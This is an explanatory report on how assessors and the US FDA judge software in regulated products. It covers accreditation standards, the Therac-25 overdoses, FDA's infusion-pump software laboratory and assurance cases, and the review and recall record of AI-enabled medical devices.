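# How well do the people who certify software-heavy products understand the software?

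## Who checks regulated products and how their competence is judged

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product, process or organisation meets stated legal or technical requirements. Governments require it before a company may sell a pacemaker or a new car model, or put an airliner into service, and public bodies require it for many of the voting machines and security chips they buy. An assessor is anyone who does this checking: a reviewer at a regulator, a private certification company, a test laboratory, an auditor, or an engineer employed by the manufacturer and authorised to act for the regulator.

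Most of these regimes were developed for mechanical and electrical products, but much of what assessors now judge is software. An assessor can approve software without understanding it, by checking that the file contains every required document and that the manufacturer's tests all passed. This may go unnoticed, because the software may happen to be sound, and if it isn't, the fault may stay hidden for years. One can judge assessors' understanding by examining them directly, which is the purpose of accreditation, or by looking at what went wrong with products after they were approved.

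### Four arrangements

Regulators rely on four broad arrangements, which differ in who pays and who picks the assessor.

| Arrangement | Example | Who pays | Who chooses the assessor | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government reviewer | Device reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Taxpayers, plus fees from manufacturers | The agency | Legislators, government auditors, courts |
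| Notified body (usually a private company) | Certifiers of medical devices in the European Union | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The national authority that designated it |
| Accredited laboratory | Test laboratories for US voting machines | Usually the manufacturer | Usually the manufacturer, from a list | An accreditation body, sometimes a government programme too |
| Delegated company engineer | Boeing staff acting for the US Federal Aviation Administration | The manufacturer, as employer | The manufacturer, under the regulator's rules | The regulator |

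A private assessor that turns products down can lose clients to one that does not. However, private assessors tend to know the product better than government reviewers do. A delegated engineer may have worked on a system for years, while a government reviewer sees a file. The agency also competes for software engineers with the firms it regulates. According to *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, FDA's oversight of medical products has been on GAO's high-risk list since 2009, in part because of staffing problems that remain only partly solved. Second opinions on an assessor's work are rare. The European Union has expert panels that review notified bodies' conclusions about novel and high-risk devices, and the panels have often disagreed with them, according to *How to Make Medical Device Registry Data Fit for Purpose*.

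### The chain of accreditation

Accreditation is a formal finding that an assessor is competent for a defined scope of work. The bodies that make such findings must meet an international standard, ISO/IEC 17011 (ISO, 2017), and they evaluate one another against it. ISO reviewed and confirmed the standard in 2023. Since 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026) has run the arrangement under which members recognise each other's accreditations. The organisation replaced the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF).

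Accreditation bodies assess testing laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, bodies that certify products against ISO/IEC 17065, and bodies that audit management systems against ISO/IEC 17021-1. A German buyer can rely on a test report from a laboratory in Ohio because an American accreditation body vouches for the laboratory, and other accreditation bodies vouch for the American one. Management-system auditors examine how a company organises its work, for instance whether it has a procedure for testing software, but not the software itself. Accreditation does not cover FDA reviewers, delegated engineers, or the notified bodies for medical devices, which EU member states designate under separate rules.

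The standards set very similar requirements for staff competence. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to document the education, training, technical knowledge, skills and experience needed for each job that affects its results, keep records showing that its staff have them, and keep monitoring their work. ISO/IEC 17065 requires product certifiers to set competence criteria for each function in the certification process and to authorise staff formally. International Accreditation Service (2021), an American accreditation body, lists the requirements of ISO/IEC 17021-1 as documented criteria, an initial evaluation, continued monitoring, and proof of competence before a person takes responsibility for any activity. European Accreditation adds that certifiers must write their competence criteria as knowledge and skills rather than qualifications, because having taken a course does not prove that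 the course worked. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 17011:2017* (2018), the British edition of the standard for accreditation bodies, has an annex on the knowledge and skills those bodies' own staff need, but the annex is "informative", meaning that it is not binding.

None of the four standards lists what an assessor must know about software, and the assessor's employer writes most of the competence criteria. Supplements for particular fields, such as ISO/IEC 42006 for auditors of AI management systems, are somewhat more specific.

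A certifier must show that its way of evaluating its auditors is effective. Accredia (2011), the Italian accreditation body, lists records, feedback, interviews, observation and examinations as possible methods. Accreditation bodies use similar evidence. The laboratory checklist of PJLA, an American accreditation body, has a column where assessors record the documents, observations and interview results behind each finding, and a warning to assess against the standard and not the checklist.

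The most detailed rules are for management-system certifiers and appear in IAF's *Witnessing Activities for the Accreditation of Management Systems Certification Bodies* (2019). In a file review, the accreditation body reads the records of one certification to check whether the certifier followed its own procedures. This can reveal a skipped step or a team without the required background, but it is unlikely to reveal a fault the auditors missed, because the file won't mention it.

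In a witnessed assessment, staff from the accreditation body watch the auditors work with a client, normally for the whole audit. They may read the same documents as the auditors, but they may not question the client or offer opinions during the audit. Their report covers the team's competence, its sampling and interviewing, and any significant findings it missed. A client that refuses the visit without good reason can lose its accredited certificate. Of all the checks in the chain, this one comes closest to testing whether auditors find faults. However, the certifier knows in advance who will be watching, and the accreditation staff learn of a missed fault only if they notice it themselves.

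Proficiency tests avoid that last difficulty, because the tester already knows what is wrong with the item. The US National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program uses them alongside on-site assessment. A laboratory with substantial failings may have to pay for a further visit under the federal rule that Lexaris reproduces. *NIST Handbook 150* (Leaman and Hackett, 2020), the programme's handbook, defines competence as the ability to run tests to specified standards and to produce accurate, technically valid results that are fit for purpose. This definition ties competence to a test method, and the accreditation document names the methods it covers. A laboratory can therefore be fully competent at running a method that is poor at finding faults in software.

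### Why software is harder to assess than hardware

FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) gives the most useful official account of how software differs from hardware. FDA has since replaced its section on production and quality-system software, but the passages on software and hardware stand. Much can go wrong in manufacturing hardware, and assessors have long experience of checking samples and tolerances. Software is easy to copy exactly, so nearly all its faults come from design and development, and a design fault is in every unit sold.

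Small software faults can also have very large effects. Kevin Fu, a computer scientist then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, contrasted software with nails at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Other Select Topics*. A variation of a ten-thousandth of an inch in a one-inch nail does not matter, but a single error that turns a 20 mL entry on an infusion pump into 200 mL may kill the patient. An engineer can make a beam thicker than it needs to be, but software generally has no comparable safety margin.

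The same property makes software hard to test thoroughly. A beam that holds at 100 kg and at 200 kg will hold at 150 kg, so a few well-chosen loads cover the range. A program that gives the right answer at 100 and 200 may fail at 150, because programs branch, executing different instructions for different inputs. Thirty independent yes-or-no branches give more than a billion paths. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible pairs of inputs, and a machine testing a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Tests can cover only a tiny fraction of these possibilities, which is why FDA tells developers to combine testing with code inspection and a controlled development process.

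Software can also change after approval, so the product in use a year later may differ from the one the assessor saw. Even a change of a few lines can cause serious trouble in a distant part of the program. The FDA examined 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998 and attributed 242 of them (7.7%) to software. In 192 of those 242 (79%), a change made after the software's initial production and distribution introduced the defect. These figures are nearly thirty years old and predate routine updates over the internet, which have made changes easier.

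Many failures originate in the requirements, the statement of what the software is supposed to do. Fu told the workshop that coding errors make the news but are not the primary source of problems with medical devices. Fu and colleagues had shown that they could use radio to make an implantable defibrillator induce ventricular fibrillation, a deadly heart rhythm. Fu attributed this to the specification, which should have ruled out commands from an unauthorised person. An assessor who matched every written requirement to a passed test would probably have missed the problem, because the necessary requirement had never been written down. This is the weakness of checklist assessment, which confirms that the required documents and steps exist without testing whether the product does what they say.

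A skilled reviewer of conventional software can read the source code, find the rules the programmer wrote, and dispute them. Assessors lose this tool with machine learning, because the programmer writes a training procedure and the system's behaviour comes from data. The source code of an image classifier may be much the same whether the system learned to recognise tumours or cats. Its behaviour depends on numerical weights, often many millions of them, which a reviewer cannot read as rules. The assessor therefore has to rely on test results and ask where the test cases came from, because a classifier that does well on scans from three hospitals may do worse at a fourth with a different scanner.

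Machine learning also makes the problems with requirements worse. Nobody can write a full specification of what a tumour looks like, so developers use labelled examples instead, and mistakes in the labels pass into the product. Retraining can change how the product behaves on any case, including those the earlier version handled correctly. Comparing the old and new source code is a common way to decide what to retest after an update, but assessors learn very little from it when the model has been retrained.

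### What recalls can show about assessors

A recall is a correction or removal of a product already on the market because it is defective or breaks the rules. Recalls are public and easy to count, but they are an imperfect measure of the defects assessors missed, meaning faults present at approval and found only later. A recall may instead reflect a change made after approval, as most software recalls of the 1990s did, or closer monitoring of the product.

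FDA has two main routes to market. Premarket approval, for high-risk devices, requires the manufacturer to give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually through a clinical trial. The 510(k) route requires only that a device be substantially equivalent to one already on sale, called a predicate. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) followed 28,556 devices for between two and twelve years. After adjusting for time on the market, they found that devices from the stricter route had 2.7 times the recall rate of 510(k) devices. For class I recalls, FDA's category for a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, the ratio was 7.3. High-risk devices are more dangerous when they fail, and manufacturers and regulators study them more closely after approval, so their higher recall rates are not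 evidence that thorough review makes devices worse.

Recall counts also depend on manufacturers, which identified the problem in 96% of the 3,934 device recalls GAO counted in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. FDA identified the problem in the other 4%. Where companies report harm late or badly, recalls will come late or not at all. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm people* (Kenner, 2026) reports that researchers found FDA had let some companies submit incomplete, inaccurate and delayed information, which left at least 12,000 adverse events out of the count.

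These cautions apply to two large studies. *Premarket clinical evidence strength and recalls of high-risk therapeutic medical devices* (Mooghali, Arshad and colleagues, 2026) examined 193 devices that received premarket approval from 2014 to 2023. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls of high-risk medical devices* (Craven, 2026) reports that by July 2025, 68 of them (35.2%) had undergone a serious recall and 20 (10.4%) a class I recall. The median recall came 2.6 years after approval. The study traced 71.7% of recalls to premarket causes, most often the design, and 10.6% to postmarket causes.

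That 71.7% is about as close as recall data come to a share of missed defects, but a better reviewer might not have caught them. The main clinical studies behind the approvals followed patients for a median of six to nine months, and some faults appear only in more patients over a longer time. Serious recalls affected 40.0% of the devices for which FDA had required a further study after approval, compared with 22.6% of the rest. This could mean that reviewers correctly sensed which devices were risky, or that the extra studies found faults that went unnoticed in other devices. Few other features of the devices or their evidence were associated with recall, but the class I group had only 20 devices, so the study could easily have missed moderate effects.

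Everhart and colleagues (2023), in *Association Between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices Receiving 510(k) Clearance*, took the other approach, with a far larger sample of 35,176 devices cleared from 2003 to 2018. They used an algorithm to extract the predicates cited in each application, and followed recalls to the end of 2020. FDA records showed class I or class II (middle-risk) recalls for 4,007 devices (11.4%). Devices whose predicates had three or more ongoing recalls were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be recalled (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 15.8) than devices whose predicates had none. This reveals more about assessors than a recall rate alone, because the warning sign already existed when the devices were cleared. However, only 0.8% of devices had such predicates, and the association may only reflect that some types of device are prone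 to problems. Neither study examines software separately, and *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* suggests that later changes can make it much harder to link recalls to the original review. Its 373 approved devices had accumulated 10,766 supplements, mostly for modifications, and devices with more supplements were more likely to be recalled.

The larger gap is that recalls count only the defective products that assessors missed. Suppose two assessors each approved ten products that later proved defective. If one also stopped 90 defective products and the other stopped five, the first caught 90% of the defective products and the second caught a third, but their recall records would be identical. Regulators seldom publish how many defects their assessors catch, and manufacturers have no reason to publicize the faults they fix during review.

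## Infusion pumps and the software laboratory at the US Food and Drug Administration

The FDA had little experience with computerised medical devices in 1985, when the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, began giving patients massive overdoses. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) had installed eleven of the machines, five in the United States and six in Canada. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government records. They counted six overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and at least three of the patients died from the effects.

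### The Therac-25

AECL brought the Therac-25 to market through the less demanding 510(k) route. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that kept the beam off when the machine was set up wrongly. In the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection and left out some of the protective hardware. AECL excluded software errors from its March 1983 safety analysis, on the ground that extensive testing had reduced them. It still put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10^-11, and gave no justification for the number.

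One of the faults was a race condition, in which the outcome depends on the timing of two parts of a program that run at once. The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. Each mode needed its own beam settings and its own setting for the turntable that moved equipment into the beam's path. In March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray out of habit, went back up to change it to "e" for electron, and returned to the bottom of the screen, all within about eight seconds. The magnets that steer the beam took about eight seconds to set, and the program did not check for edits during most of that time. One part of the program therefore kept the X-ray settings for the beam, while another part read the new entry and moved the turntable to the electron position.

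The console showed an underdose, 6 units out of the 202 requested, and the operator pressed the key to proceed, as she usually did when the machine paused. The patient's prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later simulations suggested that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads, and he died five months later. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce the fault. After the machine injured a second patient three weeks later, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until he could produce the error at will, and found that it depended on fast typing. The Therac-20 had the same fault, but it only blew fuses on that machine because the hardware kept the beam off.

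The FDA declared the Therac-25 defective in May 1986 and required a corrective action plan. AECL, the manufacturer, submitted a plan and five revisions over thirteen months. FDA reviewers asked for the software requirements, the development procedures, a detailed test plan, and an analysis of how the changed code would interact with the rest of the program. AECL replied that it had no single test plan because it had exercised the hardware and software together over many years.

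The reviewers were good at finding problems visible in the paperwork. They objected when AECL proposed to let operators continue with one keystroke after some dose malfunctions. They noticed that a circuit description had "high" signals where it should have had "low" ones. One reviewer saw that the final test data, as written, showed that a software fix did not work. AECL then discovered that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly.

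However, the reviewers could not tell what else was wrong with the program. In December 1986 they accepted that AECL's changes appeared to correct the faults behind the Tyler accidents. Five weeks later a patient in Yakima, Washington, received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86 because of a fault in another part of the software. An internal FDA memo of February 1987, which Leveson and Turner reproduce, called it "impossible" for the agency's device centre to find all the software's potential failure modes. FDA asked AECL to tell hospitals to stop routine use of the machine and required a hardware interlock on the turntable.

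This was probably the right response, because an interlock can stop an overdose from a fault that nobody has found. A consultant hired by AECL later inspected parts of the code but could not be highly confident in two important functions, because the code was complex and time was short. AECL fitted independent interlocks for those too. Leveson and Turner judge FDA's response impressive for an agency with so little experience of such problems, though they credit users, rather than the regulator or the manufacturer, with finding the problems.

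### Why document review passed faulty pumps

An infusion pump delivers drugs or nutrients into a patient's body at a programmed rate. American hospitals and other healthcare settings had more than two million pumps in 2006. According to FDA's *White Paper* (2010), the agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving the pumps from 2005 to 2009, and manufacturers conducted 87 recalls, 14 of them class I and 70 class II. FDAnews' *FDA Targets Infusion Pumps in First Classwide Action* (2010) reports more than 500 associated deaths. FDA concluded that many of the adverse events came from poor design and engineering, and that the problems occurred across manufacturers and types of pump. Some of the events were user errors, and an adverse event report does not establish that the pump was to blame.

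Some pumps failed to sound an alarm when they should have, and others sounded one for no reason. One had a fault called key bounce, which made it occasionally register a single keypress as two, so a nurse who typed 10 could get 100. Key bounce usually happens because a key's contacts vibrate briefly when someone presses it, producing extra signals that the software must ignore. In a presentation that the National Academies summarised, Kevin Fu described a Baxter pump that shut down with the message "buffer overflow" while giving a patient three drugs. The patient's intracranial pressure rose, and brain death followed. Baxter eventually traced the failure to a small coding error in a software upgrade. Fu also described an implanted pump whose programming screen had no labels on the boxes for hours, minutes and seconds. It delivered a 20-hour dose in 20 minutes, and the patient lost consciousness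 while driving and died.

FDA has said that its reviews missed such faults because they concentrated on the manufacturer's development process and on tests of the finished system. A good process makes errors less likely, but it is only indirect evidence about the resulting software. System tests could not supply the missing evidence, because a modern pump could have more than 100,000 lines of code. A reviewer of the pump with key bounce might have seen a requirement that the pump accept typed doses, and a test in which someone typed 10 and the screen showed 10. Both documents could have been accurate, because the fault appeared only occasionally.

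FDA historically lacked the resources to read manufacturers' code, according to Medical Design Briefs' *Static Analysis Helps FDA Investigate Infusion Pump Defects*. FDA also did not require anyone else independent of the manufacturer to read the code.

### Static analysis

FDA's device centre had its own Laboratory of Software Engineering, whose staff had been publishing on pump software since at least 2007. One of their methods was static analysis, which uses a computer to look for faults in source code without running it. In ordinary testing, an engineer runs the program with particular numbers, such as a rate of 5 mL per hour. A static analysis tool replaces the numbers with symbols that stand for any permitted value, follows the different routes through the code, and records what must be true on each, so one pass can cover an enormous number of inputs. The tool issues a warning where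 a route could lead to certain errors, such as the buffer overflow that stopped the Baxter pump, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold.

The second Yakima accident provides a small example. Before treatment, the Therac-25 was supposed to check that its turntable was in position. In simplified form, the program repeated these two steps several hundred times while the operator set up the machine:

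```
counter = counter + 1
if counter is not 0, check the turntable
```

The programmer used zero to mean that nothing needed checking. The counter was a single byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so adding one to 255 returned it to zero. On every 256th pass, the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong place.

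Someone reviewing the documents would have read that the software checks the turntable, which it nearly always did. Testing would probably not have helped much. If the button press was equally likely to fall on any pass, each test had a 1 in 256 chance of exposing the fault, and 100 tests would have missed it about two times in three.

A suitable static analysis tool does not depend on this luck. It records that the counter can hold nothing above 255 and that the program keeps adding one without limit, so it can warn that the counter may overflow and return to zero. An engineer still has to decide whether the warning matters, because counters in many programs return to zero harmlessly. Here it matters, because a zero switches off a safety check in the next line. AECL repaired the fault by setting the variable to a fixed nonzero number on each pass.

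The method would not have found the missing labels on the implanted pump, because the code did what its programmers intended. It might also have missed the key bounce, since the code alone does not show how long a key's contacts vibrate.

The FDA first used static analysis mostly to investigate devices that had already failed. The Gray Sheet's *CDRH Software Forensics Lab* describes a substantial investment in this work and the agency's hope that manufacturers would eventually pay for such analysis before selling their devices. The best published result is for a widely used device with 200,000 lines of code. According to Medical Design Briefs, the manufacturer knew of 118 bugs from complaints, and static analysis found 82 of them (69%), plus 45 that nobody had reported. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Static Analysis* reports an FDA case study, possibly of the same device, in which the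 analysis took 210 person-hours and found more than 100 defects. That is about five weeks' work for one engineer, which seems affordable for a device that may be used on thousands of patients.

These results are encouraging, but a vice-president of GrammaTech, the company that sells the tool, wrote the article that gives the detection rate. The article does not report how many of the 45 new errors could have hurt someone, or how many false warnings the engineers had to discard. The tool also missed 36 of the known bugs. The FDA chose a device that had failed in use, so the tool might find fewer errors in a typical new pump.

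In a letter of 23 April 2010, FDA offered to do this analysis for pump manufacturers before they applied for clearance. A manufacturer that accepted would get an expert search for bugs, but would also be giving its regulator a list of them. FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* lists the offer among the agency's accomplishments but does not say how many manufacturers accepted, and FDA does not appear to have published the number elsewhere.

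### The generic pump and the assurance case

Static analysis requires finished code, and design errors are expensive to fix once the code is written. The laboratory also worked on models, simplified descriptions of a pump's behaviour that engineers can check before anyone writes the final program. It worked with the University of Pennsylvania and the Fraunhofer Center for Experimental Software Engineering in Maryland to develop a generic model of a patient-controlled pain pump, which gives a dose when the patient presses a button. The team published a sample hazard analysis and a set of safety requirements that any manufacturer could adapt.

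A safety requirement for such a pump might be that pressing the button during an alarm never releases a dose. Engineers can check that this holds in every state the model can reach, then prove that software derived from the model behaves the same way. Manufacturers can also compare their own requirements with the published list, which partly addresses the problem of missing requirements. But the proof depends on the model, and a real pump may differ from the model in ways that matter, such as having a key that bounces. The FDA lists later research on hazards in insulin pumps and user interfaces.

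FDA also asked manufacturers for an assurance case, a structured argument that the pump is safe. FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* divides an assurance case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. For key bounce, the claim might be that the pump registers each keypress once. The manufacturer could argue that the software ignores a second signal from the same key within a set number of milliseconds, and that the contacts always settle before then. The evidence would be measurements of the contacts and tests of the software.

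When the reasoning is laid out like this, a reviewer can ask whether the manufacturer measured new keys or keys worn by years of use. A conventional file might contain the same measurements with no explanation of why the manufacturer considered them sufficient. FDA also recommended that manufacturers argue separately that their list of hazards was complete. Its reviewers compared manufacturers' arguments with reports of problems with pumps already in use.

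The manufacturer still writes the assurance case, and it can write a persuasive argument for a faulty product. A reviewer needs to know a good deal about software to notice where the argument doesn't match the product. In August 2010, FDA considered the first attempts at assurance cases not particularly successful, according to The Gray Sheet's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* (2010).

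FDA then ran a pilot covering 30 submissions made between April 2010 and August 2012. FDA reports that manufacturers took longer to answer its questions but withdrew fewer applications, and that it cleared more pumps without a significant change in its own review time. These results measure how smoothly the reviews went. The higher clearance rate could mean that the pumps were better, or that the new format made them look better.

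In 2010 FDA also planned to turn its draft guidance into a regulation. The final guidance, issued in December 2014, only recommends assurance cases, and manufacturers may use another approach that satisfies the law. Since 2023, pumps have generally fallen under FDA's "enhanced" level of software documentation, which also concerns what manufacturers should put in the file.

### Recalls before and after the initiative

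Software was causing a growing share of device recalls long before 2010. Fu told a workshop summarised by the National Academies that software accounted for 6% of recalls from 1983 to 1997 and 11.3% from 1999 to 2005. Over the same periods, the share of recalled devices that relied on software rose from 24% to 49%. In both periods, software therefore caused roughly a quarter of the recalls of devices that relied on it. This suggests that the increase came mainly from more devices using software rather than from software becoming less reliable.

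Alemzadeh and colleagues (2013) studied 5,294 recalls from 2006 to 2011. According to the summary in *Evidence-based clinical engineering*, 1,210 of the recalls involved computers, and software bugs accounted for 64% of these. That is about 15% of all recalls, somewhat above the earlier figures, although researchers differ in what they count. Fu reported just over 537 recalls of devices that used software from 2002 to 2010, less than half the 1,210 computer-related recalls that Alemzadeh and colleagues found in six years. Some trade articles make much stronger claims. Medical Design Briefs cites FDA data for the claim that one in three devices that use software has been recalled because the software failed. Recall records alone cannot support this, since they omit devices that were never recalled.

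*A Hazard Analysis of Class I Recalls of Infusion Pumps* covers 2001 to 2017. Class I recalls peaked in 2013, which had 20% of the total, and then gradually declined. The years 2012 to 2015 together had 53%. FDA had begun inspecting all 20 registered manufacturers in November 2011, and the inspections probably brought some old faults to light. If so, the surge in recalls after the initiative was partly a sign that it was working. The later decline would also be expected if manufacturers had worked through a backlog of bad designs.

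The decline did not last. In *FDA Infusion Pump Recalls*, a consultant's analysis of FDA's databases up to June 2026, Chen (2026) counts 27 class I records in 2020, 18 in 2023, 17 in 2024 and 27 in 2025. FDA had reported 14 class I recalls for the five years from 2005 to 2009.

The increase is almost certainly smaller than these figures suggest. Chen includes implanted pumps, which FDA left out, and only 584 of the 1,180 records in the analysis have a classification, which older records are more likely to lack. One recall can also produce several records. For 2020, *Sustained Reduction in Intravenous Pump Turnaround Time Using Lean Methodology* reports 10 pump recalls out of 32 device recalls, a total so low that it presumably covers only the most serious kind. Still, none of these counts gives much reason to think that serious pump recalls have become rare.

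The word "software" appears in 145 of the 1,180 stated reasons and "alarm" in 124, together at most 23%. This count does not support Chen's claim that software and alarm defects "dominate" the causes, though the true share could be higher because a keyword search will miss software faults that the manufacturer described in other terms.

Smiths Medical and Hospira each account for 18 of the 189 class I records. ICU Medical acquired Hospira's pump business and later, in January 2022, bought Smiths Medical. One recent Smiths recall involved the CADD-Solis, a portable pump that could falsely report a blockage and so interrupt or delay the delivery of high-risk drugs. Chen groups this with software and alarm defects. An assurance case should have covered it, because false alarms were among the faults FDA had singled out in 2010.

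Two other recalls from 2025 differed because the wrong code reached the pumps after FDA clearance, so even the best possible analysis of the cleared code would not have prevented them. Baxter's Sigma Spectrum pump comes in two versions, and some pumps received the software meant for the other version, which made their flow rates inaccurate. Zyno Medical released incorrect, unvalidated software for its Z-800 pumps, which affected air detection, alarm volume and protection against reverse flow.

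Software faults continued into 2026. GMJ News' *Fresenius Kabi Issues Software Correction for Ivenix Infusion Pumps* (2026) reports that a fault could make a pump display the wrong battery status, and that FDA advised keeping affected pumps plugged in until they had the corrected software. Other serious recalls had little to do with software. In October 2026, FDA warned that certain tubing sets for BD's Alaris pumps performed worse than BD had disclosed, especially at rates below 1 mL per hour, according to *FDA Updates BD Alaris Infusion Set Recall, Warns of Worse Pump Performance* (2026).

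No published evidence separates the laboratory's effect from that of other changes. FDA sent its letter, issued the draft guidance and began asking for assurance cases at about the same time, and the inspections followed within two years. Meanwhile, pumps were becoming more complex and manufacturers were merging. The laboratory's engineers could find faults that document review had missed, at least in the device they examined. Whether this made pumps safer depends heavily on how many pumps they examined before sale and whether manufacturers fixed the faults they found. If FDA published a list of the pumps examined before sale, researchers could compare their later software recalls with those of similar pumps. However, manufacturers confident enough to volunteer their code may have had better software to begin with.

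## AI-enabled medical devices at the US Food and Drug Administration

The pump laboratory's engineers looked for faults in code that a programmer had written, but much of an AI-enabled device's behaviour comes from training data. FDA's public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised starts in 1995. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counts ten authorisations in the first ten years and 253 in 2024. The list had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, and none of the devices used generative AI. About three-quarters are for radiology. The number of authorised devices is probably somewhat higher, because FDA adds a device only after publishing a summary of its decision, according to its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*.

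Of the 1,247 devices on an earlier version of the list, 96% were cleared through the 510(k) route, which compares a new device with an older one, called the predicate. The predicate does not have to use AI. A new AI program can count as equivalent to conventional software with the same intended use if it raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness.

### Specialists and who pays for them

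FDA's device centre, the Center for Devices and Radiological Health, assigns each application to a medical field such as radiology or cardiology. A cardiology reviewer who knows a great deal about heart rhythms may know little about neural networks, and it would be wasteful for every division to hire its own machine-learning experts. In September 2020 the device centre launched a Digital Health Center of Excellence (Oakes, 2020, *FDA launches digital health center of excellence*). In a presentation the following January, FDA (2021) said the new centre's services included digital health expertise for the whole agency, staff training, and ways to share work and avoid duplicating it. Divisions can therefore share specialists, but this helps only when the reviewer in charge of an application recognises the need for one.

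Manufacturers paid for much of the hiring through fees, under agreements that FDA negotiates with industry and Congress enacts every five years. Scott Whitaker, head of the device industry's trade association AdvaMed, said the current agreement had let FDA hire experts in AI, cybersecurity and medical software over the previous two years, according to RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists. These experts are hard to keep because they can typically earn more in the private sector, according to Fortune (2025).

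### What a reviewer examines

FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), describes what the agency wants in a submission for an AI-enabled device, such as a program that marks possible tumours on chest scans. The recommendations are not binding, but they draw on FDA's experience of reviewing such devices.

The reviewer starts with the intended use. The company should describe the patients, the compatible scanners, the people who will read the output, and how much of the existing work the program automates. A program that moves suspicious scans to the top of a radiologist's queue can do harm by delaying other scans. A program that clears scans without a radiologist can do far more harm, so the reviewer should expect stronger evidence for it.

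For both the training and the test data, FDA also asks which hospitals supplied the scans, when and with what equipment the scans were taken, and how the company decided which ones really showed a tumour. If clinicians decided, FDA asks how many there were, what their qualifications were, and how often they disagreed.

These details matter because a model can learn the wrong thing and still score well. In FDA's example, a model trained on skin images with a ruler beside each melanoma may learn to recognise rulers. Testing it on images from the same clinic would not expose the mistake, because those images would have rulers too. FDA therefore says that test data should generally come from different sites from the training data, and suggests using at least three geographically diverse US sites. It also asks how the company kept the test data away from the model's developers.

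The reviewer then looks at performance by subgroup, such as age, sex, disease type or scanner, because an average can hide a serious weakness. If a program finds 95% of 900 tumours scanned on one manufacturer's machines and 60% of 100 tumours scanned on another's, its overall score is 91.5%. Scores for small subgroups are imprecise. A program that finds 18 of 20 tumours in patients under 40 scores 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%, so the reviewer learns little about how well it works in younger patients.

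Finally, the company may submit a predetermined change control plan to get specified later updates approved in advance. FDA's final guidance on these plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). In the plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. The plan for the chest program might allow retraining on scans from a new machine if the retrained version still finds at least 90% of the tumours in a fixed test set. The company could then release the update without another submission.

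A reviewer who approves a plan judges a procedure for changing the product but does not see the changed product. This is a weakness, since changes made after release caused most of the software recalls FDA examined in the 1990s. Updates are also common. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software-version updates. Even so, the plans may be an improvement, because a manufacturer without one decides for itself whether a change is significant enough to need a new submission.

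### What the reviewer does not rerun

Nearly all of this evidence is the manufacturer's own account. FDA's recommendations call for descriptions, protocols and results rather than the training scans or a working copy of the model. Reviewers can ask for more, but they do not normally retrain the model, run it on new cases, or recalculate its scores from the original scans. FDA wants a description detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent model, but a reviewer could not build one without the training data. During a 510(k) review, FDA also generally does not assess whether the manufacturer complies with the quality-system rules.

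This can miss overstated performance. Suppose a company builds ten versions of the chest program, each of which would find 85% of tumours in ordinary use, and tests them all on the same 200 cases. Some will score higher than others by chance, and if their errors are independent, the best will score about 89% on average. A company that submits only that result will overstate its product's performance by about four percentage points on average, even if every number in the file is accurate.

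FDA asks which version of the software the company tested and how that differs from the version for sale, partly to make sure that nobody adjusted the model after seeing the test results. But the reviewer has to rely on the company's answer. Running the software on cases the company had never seen would be a much better check, though collecting and labeling those cases for each type of device would be expensive.

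### What the recall studies found

The best-known evidence on how these devices perform after authorisation comes from *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), a short study in JAMA Health Forum. Lee and colleagues matched 950 AI-enabled devices to FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%), in 182 recall events. Of those events, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, roughly double the proportion for 510(k) devices in general. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 events.

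Lee and colleagues also classified each device by whether its public FDA summary reported a test on patients or patient data. After adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period, they found that devices without a reported test had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of recall of those from private companies. One possible reason is that large companies sell more units, so more users have a chance to notice a fault.

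The figure for early recalls is less alarming than it looks because it counts recall events rather than devices, and some devices had many. Only about 3.4% of devices had a recall in their first year. Many of the devices were also too new to have had later recalls. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), FDA's parent department, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers but remained committed to safe and effective devices, including those with AI.

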